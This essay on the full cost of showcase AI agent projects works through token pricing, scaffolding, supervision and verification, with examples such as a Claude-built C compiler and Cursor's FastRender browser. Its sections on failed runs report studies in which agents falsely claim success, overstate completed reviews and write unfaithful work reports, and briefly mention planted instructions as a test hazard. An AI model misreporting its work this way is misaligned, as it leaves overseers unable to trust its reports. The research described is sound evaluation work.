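# The full cost of showcase demonstrations of autonomous AI work

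## What a headline cost covers and what it leaves out

AI developers and researchers publish showcases of what AI agents can do with little human help. In recent ones, agents have built compilers and web browsers and proved theorems. The announcement often gives a single dollar figure, the headline cost, which usually covers only the computing. The full cost is higher because people also have to build the software the agents run in, monitor the agents and check their output, and because some attempts fail.

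One such project is a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote one from scratch in two weeks for just under $20,000. Carlini labels that sum as API cost, meaning the charge for calling the model from other software. It is informative as an API cost, but it leaves out Carlini's own time, although most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. It also leaves out attempts at the same compiler by earlier models in the same series, and later repairs by outsiders. John Regehr, a computer scientist, fixed 11 bugs before an overnight round of about 200,000 automatic tests found no more cases where the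 compiler produced wrong code.

### Agents, runs and bills

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers run it in a loop with tools. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) describes this loop. On each turn, a program sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and the whole history so far. The model replies with a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as compiling a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything again. A run is one attempt from start to stop, and it may take two turns or two hundred.

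Engineers call the software, prompts, tests and permissions around the model a scaffold, or harness. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold along with the model, and that a restrictive scaffold can hold a capable model back. The same model can therefore produce different work, at a different price, in a different scaffold.

Providers bill by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. They quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output than for input. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the usual formula for a run with x input tokens and y output tokens:

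cost of a run = (input price × x) + (output price × y)

Anthropic's rate card lists Opus 4.7 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, a run with 3 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $15 + $5 = $20. The actual cost would probably be lower, because an agent's history goes back to the model on every turn, so the provider has already processed most of the input and sells this cached input at a discount. For Opus 4.7, the cached rate is $0.50 per million tokens. If 2.5 million of the 3 million input tokens are repeats, the input cost drops from $15 to $3.75 and the run costs $8.75, excluding a surcharge for storing the text. Anthropic has since cut the cached rate further, to a twentieth of the ordinary input price for Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Fable 5.2.

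Token totals alone do not explain the $20,000 cost. Carlini reports 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which would cost $10,000 + $3,500 = $13,500 at undiscounted Opus 4.7 rates. Carlini used the preceding model, Opus 4.6, and gives no breakdown of the cost. The gap might come from storage surcharges or from repeated input that the 2 billion leaves out. Because Carlini works for Anthropic, which sells the tokens, the $20,000 is best read as the list price an outside customer would pay for the same usage, not as Anthropic's cost to supply it.

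### The accounting formula

A fuller account adds four costs together and divides by what they bought:

cost per accepted result = (R + S + H + V) / n

R is the cost of all runs, including failed ones. S is the cost of engineering the scaffold. H is the cost of human supervision while the agents work. V is the cost of verification and repair, which means checking whether the output is correct and fit for its purpose, and fixing it where it is not. The divisor n is the number of accepted results, meaning outputs that pass a stated test of success.

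Suppose a firm wants agents to translate software libraries from one programming language into another. It pays for 20 runs at $30 each, so R is $600. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 20 hours on the scaffold (S = $2,000), 5 hours supervising (H = $500) and 9 hours checking and repairing the translations (V = $900). Eight translations pass, so the full cost is $4,000, or $500 per accepted translation. The firm could truthfully announce that an agent had translated a library for $30. It could also divide the cost of all 20 runs by the eight successes and announce $75. Both figures would be correct, but neither includes the $3,400 spent on the engineer's time.

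*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines cost-of-pass, the expected cost of a correct solution, as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. With eight successes in twenty runs at $30 each, that is $30 / 0.4 = $75. This measure is the closest precursor to the formula above, which reduces to it when S, H and V are all zero. Treating those terms as zero is a fair approximation for the questions in the paper, such as competition mathematics with known answers, but a bad one for a compiler.

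A headline cost can depend heavily on which runs it counts. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team searched the operating system OpenBSD for security flaws in a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but the team warns that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Attributing the full $20,000 to that flaw would overstate its cost, because the same thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings.

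Dividing the total cost by a different unit of output can change which configuration looks cheapest, as well as the price reported. In *Vero* (2026), agents had to write software and formal proofs that it meets its specifications. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting had the largest total bill but the lowest cost per fully completed repository, at $106 compared with $182 to $464 for the other configurations. Per individual specification, the two weakest configurations were cheapest, at $0.50 and $0.53, because they completed the easy ones at little cost. The cost per repository is more useful to readers who want working repositories, and the cost per specification to those who want partial progress. More than half of the spending in these totals is estimated, so only the large gaps deserve much trust.

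Even a cost per usable result may leave out some of the costs. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write tasks for training other models, puts the cost of one usable task at $4.81 to $27.69, including the cost of writing the rejected tasks. The figure counts only the tokens of the agent that writes the tasks. It leaves out the model calls used to calibrate each task's difficulty and to judge the task.

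Over many attempts, the money spent on failed runs is part of what the successful ones cost, because nobody can buy only the runs that will succeed. There is still a reasonable objection to including failures in the price. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) keeps them separate because an average over a failed run and a successful one "produces a figure that describes neither". In that experiment, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510. A careful report will give separate figures for failed and successful runs, so that readers can see what a successful run looks like.

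### Three different questions about cost

People who ask what a showcase cost may want to know what its makers spent, what an exact repeat would cost, or what the next comparable task would cost. Each question needs its own figure because each counts different items. The main distinction is between fixed costs, which the makers pay once, and marginal cost, the extra cost of one more comparable result.

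If the firm with the libraries repeats the project exactly, using the scaffold it already has, it must still pay for all 20 runs because it cannot know which ones will fail this time. It must also supervise and check the work as before. In a second scenario, the firm moves on to eight similar libraries in a new language. The engineer needs six hours to adapt the scaffold, and the price of tokens has fallen by a third since the first project.

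| | Original project | Exact repeat | Next comparable batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs (R) | $600 | $600 | $400 |
| Scaffold (S) | $2,000 | $0 | $600 |
| Supervision (H) | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Verification and repair (V) | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Full cost | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Per accepted result (n = 8) | $500 | $250 | $300 |

A competitor without the scaffold would have to add back the $2,000, or whatever an equivalent costs to build. If the firm went on to translate 80 libraries of the original kind, the scaffold would add only $25 to each, for an average cost of $275.

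Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, measured this trade-off between fixed and repeated costs on a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Using GPT-3.5, they spent $2.71 searching for cheaper prompts, compared with $0.03 for a standard method of choosing prompts. The search cut the cost of answering 100 questions from $0.38 to $0.17 at similar accuracy. Dividing the extra upfront cost by the saving per question gives about 1,275, so the agent with the cheaper prompts costs more overall if it answers fewer questions than that.

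A showcase's headline cost can be far above its marginal cost. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app in 2026 and get it through Apple's review into the App Store. This cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app accounted for about $25. Nearly all the rest went on an agent that checked every five minutes, for ten days, whether Apple had approved the app. Setting up the scaffold took about $50 more and eight hours of human work. The total was therefore roughly $1,050 and those eight hours, plus the team's daily monitoring and log analysis, which they do not price. An exact repeat would cost about $1,000 again, but another app with less frequent checks could cost far less. The team allowed a generous budget because it wanted to find the upper limit of what the agent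 could do.

The cost of the next task can also change for reasons unrelated to the project. *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on agents that looked for compiler bugs. The day after the article came out, Anthropic released a new model and a new working mode. In Lebar's preliminary experiments, these cut the cost per medium-to-high-severity bug to perhaps a fifth of what it had been, with very large error bars.

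Different readers need different cost figures. A company choosing between agents and employees needs the cost of its own next task, plus the fixed cost if it has to build the scaffold. Forecasters of automation need marginal costs that are comparable over time and include human hours, because a task that still takes a week of an engineer's attention isn't automated, however cheap the tokens. For those who track dangerous capabilities, the makers' cost is mainly a starting point for the harder estimate of what the same result would cost somebody else. A spammer repeating the app experiment, for example, would pay for the set-up once and could then submit thousands of apps. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) caps agents' spending on attack and defence tasks in computer security and calculates the cost per solved question, which shows how success grows with the budget.

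### Why training is normally left out

The formula leaves out the cost of training the model, although training a leading model costs far more than any project described here. The developer pays for training once, and that cost can be spread over all later use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training costs $2 billion and that customers put a quadrillion tokens through the model during its life. The share of the training cost is then $2 per million tokens, or $4,280 for a project of 2.14 billion tokens, the size of Carlini's. But training would have cost the same if nobody had run that project, so the project's marginal training cost is zero. Whatever part of the training cost the developer recovers from customers is also already in the list price, and adding it again would count it twice. Comparisons with human work treat education the same way, because an engineer's fee already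 reflects years of education and the client does not pay the tuition separately.

Training costs should sometimes be counted. If a developer trains or adjusts a model specially for the showcase, that is a fixed cost of the project, like the scaffold. An unreleased model has no list price, so the bill includes no share of its training cost, and readers should at least know that. Training also matters when assessing who could reach a capability independently. A government that cannot buy access to a model, or does not want to depend on a foreign supplier, has to train its own or obtain one some other way, and the price per token is of little use in estimating its expenses.

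Kapoor and colleagues made a related distinction in 2024. They consider it reasonable for researchers testing whether a new design makes a better model to hold training compute equal rather than cost, since prices fall over time and large developers enjoy economies of scale. But they argue that dollars are the right measure for someone choosing a model or an agent to use, because that person needs to know how far prices have fallen.

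### Where the demand for cost figures comes from

Much of the current insistence on reporting costs goes back to that same paper, *AI Agents That Matter*, by five researchers at Princeton University. The paper starts from the fact that language models give varying answers, so anyone can raise a score by trying again. It cites the programming system AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries, and to over 30% with a million. A higher score reported without its cost may therefore reflect either a better agent or more spending.

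"AI Agents That Matter", a paper from Princeton, compared three published agents with much simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One of the simpler methods asked GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, with a little more randomness in later attempts. It solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45. LATS, an elaborate agent using the same model, solved 88.0% for $134.50. The papers that introduced the three agents had not reported running costs as a main result, and readers had credited the agents' planning and self-criticism with gains that plain retrying could match. "AI Agents That Matter" does not claim that planning and self-criticism are useless on harder problems. It recommends reporting costs alongside accuracy, in both dollars and token counts, so that later readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

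The two lead authors, Kapoor and Stroebl, followed this up with a public scoreboard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000 in total. Cost reporting still varies between scoreboards. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which collected data from several of them, obtained the costs of individual evaluations from Kapoor and Stroebl's scoreboard but found none on the scoreboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of command-line work.

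Nearly all of these figures are charges for model usage. Even the fixed costs in the 2024 paper are API fees for searching through prompts, a few dollars at most, and exclude wages. Leaving out wages made little difference for a benchmark of short programming problems that came with tests. In a showcase, the tests may take most of a researcher's effort, and wages can be the larger part of the total cost.

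## Deciding what counts as success, and the cost of checking it

Anyone reconstructing the cost of a showcase has to decide what counts as success before adding up the costs, because n, the number of accepted results, depends on that test. A weak test raises n by letting more results through, and it usually costs little to apply, which lowers V, the cost of verification and repair. Both effects make each result look cheaper.

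The firm with the software libraries has spent $3,100 before any checking. If it accepts any translation that compiles, checking might take one hour ($100) and 16 translations might pass, at $3,200 / 16 = $200 each. Eight passed the firm's original test, at $500 each. If the firm instead waits until customers have used the translations for a month, it might spend 19 hours on checks and repairs and end up with five that work, at $5,000 / 5 = $1,000 each, although the agents' runs are the same in all three cases.

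### FastRender, the browser that "kind of works"

Whether the web browser FastRender counted as a success depended on the test. Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, announced it in January 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reported that hundreds of agents worked on the browser at once for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Planning agents split the work into tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin put token use in the "trillions" but gave no cost. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works", and Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, counted over 6 million views. Goldman calls such runs expensive but also gives no cost.

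Two days after the announcement, a developer writing as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser from its published code. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the compiler stopped with 34 errors, automatic checks were failing, and none of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly. The post proposes that a browser should, at minimum, compile and display a trivial web page. It also concedes that Cursor had never explicitly said the browser worked.

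By 19 January Cursor had added build instructions, and the blogger and developer Simon Willison used them to get the browser running. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that the browser opened a working window and displayed Google's home page and his own blog legibly and mostly correctly, with some misdrawn buttons and quotation marks. A few days later, in a recorded conversation, Lin showed Willison pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were all usable if a little slow. JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, was off because an agent had disabled it while other agents were still writing the engine for it.

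Lin's account explains how both reports can be true. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak and that the project had accumulated nearly 30,000 commits (saved changes to the code). Lin had deliberately let agents commit code with small errors. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that when the system required every commit to be fully correct, one typo could stop all progress while many agents tried to fix the same bug. When small errors were allowed, the error rate stayed low and steady, but the code then needs a final clean-up pass before release. embedding-shapes evidently tested the code before anyone had done one. The clean-up pass belongs in the full cost, under verification and repair. Lin also says that Cursor used the browser to test the multi-agent scaffold and never meant it for outside use.

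None of these accounts from Cursor discloses what the browser cost. *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), an audit by Software Improvement Group, which sells code analysis, repeats an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens and several million dollars without naming its source. A screenshot from Lin's demonstration on 22 January allows a rough check. After about 46 hours, a counter for one group of agents showed 12.9 billion input tokens and 514 million output tokens, with 120 agents active at that moment. At that rate, about 2.4 million tokens per agent per hour, 2,000 agents would use about 0.8 trillion tokens in a week. At the Opus 4.7 prices given earlier, that would cost about $1.2 million if all the input were cached and $4.7 million if none were.

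This estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The announced browser ran on GPT-5.2, a different model with different prices, the group in the screenshot may not be typical, and 2,000 agents was the peak, not the average. Still, 10 to 20 trillion tokens looks too high for the announced week alone, unless each agent used far more tokens that week than in the later demonstration.

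Whatever the total cost was, the number of accepted results (n) was 0 on 16 January by embedding-shapes's minimum test and 1 three days later. By the standard of a browser for everyday use, n is still 0, so there is no cost per accepted result to calculate. The audit assessed ease of maintenance and gave the code 1.3 out of 5, which put it among the worst 5% of systems the auditing company sees. The company estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in code that scores 4.

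The choice of test also determines what FastRender should be compared with. Later, embedding-shapes built a browser by directing a single agent for three days. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the result has 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in FastRender at that point, and that it too displays web pages. If the test is to display static pages, one person and one agent can pass it for a tiny fraction of any plausible estimate of Cursor's bill. But a browser built by one agent can't show whether thousands of agents can work on the same code without stalling, so if that is the test, Cursor's spending bought something that embedding-shapes's did not.

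### Tests, maintainers and use

Software can count as successful if it passes automated tests, if an expert such as the project's maintainer accepts it, or if it works in use over months. Showcases usually report automated test results, which are the easiest to measure, so it matters how many of those successes would also meet the other two standards.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how far automated tests differ from maintainers' judgement in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The study uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects in which automated tests decide whether a proposed fix, or patch, succeeds. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged into their code, without being told whether a human or an AI had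 written each one. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR treats a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, and a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time scores 50%.

Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Some objections were about style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the patch broke other code or did not solve the problem.

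Suppose that each patch that passes the tests costs $3 in tokens, and that a maintainer who costs $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to review it. If the maintainer accepts half of the patches, each accepted patch costs $56 rather than $3, made up of $6 in tokens for two patches and $50 for two reviews.

There are good reasons not to apply METR's result directly to current agents. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review, and METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems have appeared in models' training data, and recommends another one.

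Automated tests can also be too strict, which makes agents look more expensive than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in such benchmarks often come from one change to the code and can reject other correct solutions. METR checked a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. At least in that sample, leniency was a much larger error than strictness.

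*Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that the coding company Cognition built on maintainers' standards. A patch passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would require for merging. Each of the 150 tasks took 40 hours to make, so the set would cost $600,000 at $100 an hour. A benchmark can spread that fixed cost over many models, but a one-off showcase cannot. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the benchmark's second version, the best result in its comparison. The gap therefore persists in models newer than those METR studied.

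A merged patch is weaker evidence of expert approval than it seems. Amplifying, which tracks agents' activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, examined 230 merged agent contributions to established projects in May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. A showcase that counts merged patches as successes may therefore include some that no person has read.

There is less evidence on how agents' code fares in use. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab which found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code after merging, but that a larger share of those modifications correct faults. *Will It Survive?* (2026) summarises similar work, in which agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as human code but needed more corrective maintenance. Survival is an ambiguous measure, because code can last for years if it works or if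 nobody uses it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the choice of measurement can determine the conclusion. More frequent corrections do suggest that some of the cost of checking is incurred after the project's accounts are closed.

### Runs that report success and have failed

The easiest test is to read the agent's final message. Early in the FastRender project, Lin found that a single agent often stopped and announced success when it was nowhere near finished. More recent models still do this.

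Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as changing a password or sending a payment. They ran each task in a clean setting and again with up to four ordinary hazards. Someone other than the user might ask for a change to the task, a record might contain a planted instruction, a message might invite the agent to alter an app outside its task, or an operation might fail without showing whether it had taken effect. A program checked for success by comparing the final state of the apps with the goal. With all the hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The agents claimed success in 81% of failed runs in the clean setting and 88% of those with the hazards.

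On these figures, a buyer who relies on the agents' own reports will underestimate the cost of each success. Assume that every successful run also reports success and that each run costs $10. In the clean setting, about 94 runs in 100 report success and about 70 succeed, so the apparent cost per success is $10.60 and the real cost is $14.40. With the hazards, about 92 runs in 100 report success but only 31 succeed, so the apparent cost rises only to $10.90 while the real cost rises to about $32.

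Stronger models fail less often, but their reports of failed runs are not much more reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate in the clean setting, at 96.6%, but claimed success in 62% of its failures. With the hazards, it succeeded in 56.0% of runs and claimed success in 82% of the rest. Lia and Dipta designed the hazards, so the drop in success would be different in other environments.

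Agents also make false reports when there are no hazards. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the models' working memory. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention that it hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A buyer who skips a second review because the agent called the first one complete is therefore skipping it in the cases where it would find the most defects.

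*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. In the cases it traced where a user challenged such a claim and the agent then admitted the error, sorting out each one took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. That excludes the time the user spent reading and thinking between messages, which is likely to cost more than the agent's time.

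### The price of checking

Lebar's search for compiler bugs cost over $10,000 in an afternoon and shows how quickly agents can produce work that a person then has to check. Lebar had first used a fuzzer, a program that generates random code, compiles it and compares its behaviour before and after compilation. A mismatch demonstrates a bug, so the fuzzer does most of the checking. An agent wrote the fuzzer, and a few days of this work cost about $1,000 at pay-per-token prices.

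Lebar then asked Claude to read the source code of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, using 50 agents at a time. The agents reported a possible bug every four minutes in the part that serves AMD's graphics chips, and almost two a minute in the part for ordinary x86 processors. These reports relied on the agents' judgement, which was sometimes wrong, and the bugs were on average less serious than those the fuzzer found. When the article appeared, Lebar had gone through about 20% of the x86 reports. One alarming bug among the 30 or so examined could silently corrupt data, and a fuzzer would have struggled to find it. Lebar thinks this bug alone could do far more than $10,000 of damage.

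Thirty reports at 20% suggests a total of about 150 for x86. If an expert who costs $100 an hour needed half an hour for each, triage would cost $7,500, not far below the token bill for the whole afternoon. Dividing $10,000 by "hundreds of plausible bugs" gives the price per report. The price per confirmed bug is that $10,000 plus the cost of triage, divided by the number of bugs left after triage. The new model and working mode that later cut Lebar's cost per serious bug were also much better at filtering out minor ones, so some of the fall in price came from automating the first stage of checking.

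Other AI models can take over part of this work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested 17 ways of adding checks to an agent, using seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Without prompting, agents followed only 6% to 14% of editing steps with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. One method rejected the agent's first claim to have finished and made it continue. Another gave the work to a critic, a separate, cheaper model that ran its own checks and reported any problems for the agent to fix. In one task, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and the new version passed the agent's own tests. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found a minus sign that the original format does not allow.

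The table gives the ranges across the designs of each type. The last column is the change in cost divided by the change in tasks solved.

| Tasks and type of check | Tasks solved | Model cost | Model cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, no added check | 55.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Terminal-Bench, rejected and told to continue | 57.2–61.1% | 1.60–1.76 | 1.44–1.70 |
| Terminal-Bench, separate critic | 62.0–64.6% | 1.13–1.25 | 0.96–1.13 |
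| SWE-bench, no added check | 70.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench, rejected and told to continue | 75.0–77.2% | 1.48–1.56 | 1.36–1.47 |
| SWE-bench, separate critic | 74.9–77.5% | 1.00–1.04 | 0.91–0.98 |

The critic roughly pays for itself in model charges, before counting any human time saved. Adding more critics brings diminishing returns. Going from one to four on Terminal-Bench raised the total cost by a third and the share of tasks solved by 3.1 points, so each solved task cost about a quarter more.

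Even with the best critic, about 35 of every 100 Terminal-Bench results were wrong. Zhang and colleagues could count them because the benchmark has its own grader. A firm with a new task has no such grader, so a person must still check the results to find the wrong ones. If checking one result costs $50, checking 100 costs $5,000 with or without the critic. The critic raises the number of good results from 55 to 65, which lowers the checking cost per good result from about $91 to $77.

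### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, checking can be cheap and reliable. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier results. Its core is a small program that experts have examined closely. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the proof, how many attempts failed, or how confident the accompanying message sounds. Computers can check even a long proof for little money, so V falls close to zero for this part of the work, and a false report of success is easy to expose.

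People still have to check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants a proof that a sorting program works and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The requirement should also have specified that the output contains the same items as the input, and a proof checker cannot detect the omission. Similar problems occur in mathematics. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something slightly different. A reader also has to look up the definitions the statement uses and make sure the proof does not rest on an extra assumption. These checks can matter for famous results. OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, for example, concerns a fluid under an outside force, which is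 a different claim from one about a fluid with no outside force.

Reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof, because a statement may take up a page and its proof thousands of lines. One careful reading can also serve everyone who later uses the result, so it is a fixed cost. Writing the proof in formal language costs money too. Binder compared the two costs and estimated that formalizing proofs cost more than finding them.

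Much ordinary software has no formal statement of correct behaviour to check it against. FastRender's agents had the official web standards in their repository, but those are mostly prose, and whether a page displays correctly is partly a judgement about how it looks. For a compiler, developers can get closer to a formal check with large test suites, although passing every test is still weaker than a proof.

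### Does verification fall behind automation?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on the difference between doing work and checking it. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to appear. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The theory would explain why chat, images and short pieces of code spread first, since a user can judge them in seconds.

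The paper argues that this gap makes it rational for a firm to deploy work that nobody has verified. Suppose a task is worth $100 to the firm, an agent does it for $5, and a thorough human check costs $60. One result in ten contains an error that does $800 of damage, of which the firm bears $100 and other people bear the rest. With the check, the firm earns $100 − $5 − $60 = $35. Without it, the firm earns $100 − $5 − $10 = $85 on average, so it skips the check. But when everyone's losses are counted, the unchecked task yields an average of only $100 − $5 − $80 = $15, which is less than the $35 it would yield with the check.

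In this example, the agent's price does not affect the decision to check, because the firm pays the $5 either way. Cheaper agents do harm by leading the firm to take on more tasks. If a run cost $50, the firm would not do a task worth $40. At $5 a run, it earns an average of $25 by doing the task unchecked, while society as a whole loses $45. A $60 check would cost more than the task is worth. Liability rules that made the firm bear the full $800 would remove the incentive to use the agent unchecked in both cases, and Catalini and colleagues recommend such reforms.

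They also expect human checking capacity to shrink, because experts learn to judge work by doing routine tasks when they are junior, and agents are taking over those tasks. Amplifying's finding on the share of agents' contributions merged without a human reviewer fits this theory. However, a sample from a single month cannot show a trend, and some of those changes may have been too trivial to need a review.

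The results on AI critics count against the simplest version of the argument. If a cheap model can find errors and prompt their repair for at most about a quarter more in model charges, part of the cost of verification falls along with the cost of automation. Another example is the detector that Yang and colleagues built, which compares an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed falsehoods and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

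Catalini and colleagues anticipate this reply and warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the models may share blind spots. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues allow a crude test of this, since the critic was always a Qwen model and so were two of the seven coding models. If shared blind spots were the main problem, the critic should have helped those two least. On Terminal-Bench it helped them most, by averages of about 15 and 10 points across the four critic designs, compared with an average of 8 for all seven models. On SWE-bench it helped them less than average, by about 1 and 4 points compared with 5. This is weak evidence, because the models also differed in how much room they had to improve. The results do not suggest that a critic from the same family is useless, but they cannot reveal errors that the benchmark's grader would miss.

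Formal proof is a stronger counterexample, because the checker is not prone to the same errors as the model that wrote the proof, and checking even a long proof costs almost nothing. For work with a complete formal specification, the cost of verification can fall as fast as the cost of automation. The theory still applies to the specification itself, because someone has to check that it matches what people want. It applies more strongly to projects like FastRender, whose standards are written mostly in prose that a proof checker cannot apply.

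## Pricing every run, including the failed ones

R, the cost of all runs, can be hard to establish even though computers count tokens exactly, because the same tokens can have several prices and makers often count only some of the runs.

### List price, subscription price and the provider's own cost

Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source assistant OpenClaw, joined OpenAI in February 2026 and later posted a bill of $1,305,088.81 for 30 days' use of its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, about 100 copies of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviewed proposed changes to OpenClaw, looked for security flaws, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. They made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, which works out at 17 cents a request and $2.16 per million tokens. The average request contained about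 79,000 tokens, as one would expect of agents that resend their whole history on every turn.

Most of that bill was for speed. Steinberger had used Codex's Fast Mode, which charges more for quicker answers, and said the bill would have been about $300,000 without it. That is 77% less, although The Next Web gives the reduction as 70%. At $300,000, the average price is $0.50 per million tokens, which is hard to explain unless most of the tokens were repeated input billed at a discount. The $300,000 figure is probably the better one to compare with engineers' wages, unless the work was urgent. The comparison would still be incomplete, because the bill comes with no count of accepted fixes from which to calculate the cost per fix.

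Steinberger did not pay either sum, because OpenAI covers the cost as research. The $1.3 million is a list price, like Carlini's $20,000.

Individual subscribers can pay far less than list price. In May 2026 Willison used a tool to price a month's tokens at list rates, which came to $1,199.79 for Anthropic's coding agent and $980.37 for OpenAI's. The two subscriptions had cost $200 together, about 9% of the combined list price. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, adds that large companies no longer get such discounts, since by April 2026 both providers were charging enterprise customers list prices for usage.

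When a developer says that a project cost $200 because it fitted within a monthly plan, that figure is a poor guide to what more of the same work would cost, though it may be what the developer paid. Providers set flat fees based on how fast people type, and a fleet of agents can use many times as much computing as providers expected. Anthropic responded by blocking subscribers from running OpenClaw on its flat-rate plans, while OpenAI allowed it for $23 a month.

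The cost to the company that runs the model is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to run its models, or 67 cents per dollar of revenue. The $4 billion also paid for ChatGPT's free users, who bring in little or nothing, so this ratio doesn't apply directly to a showcase. The computing behind a dollar of tokens sold at list price probably costs well under 67 cents.

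The provider's cost also depends on what its chips would otherwise have been doing. Running agents on chips that would have been idle costs little more than the electricity. But if the chips would have served paying customers, the provider gives up that revenue, and the list price is closer to the real cost.

List price is usually the best basis for comparing showcases, since outsiders can check it and would have to pay it. It needs a date and the name of the model. Kapoor and Stroebl used prices from 24 September 2025, when a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same text can also be a different number of tokens in different models. Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6, and Willison estimates that this made Opus 4.7 about 1.4 times as expensive to use.

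A model that costs more per token doesn't necessarily cost more per task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, but Opus 4.6 used 4.9 times as many. The two models therefore cost about the same per question.

### What the Navier–Stokes proof cost

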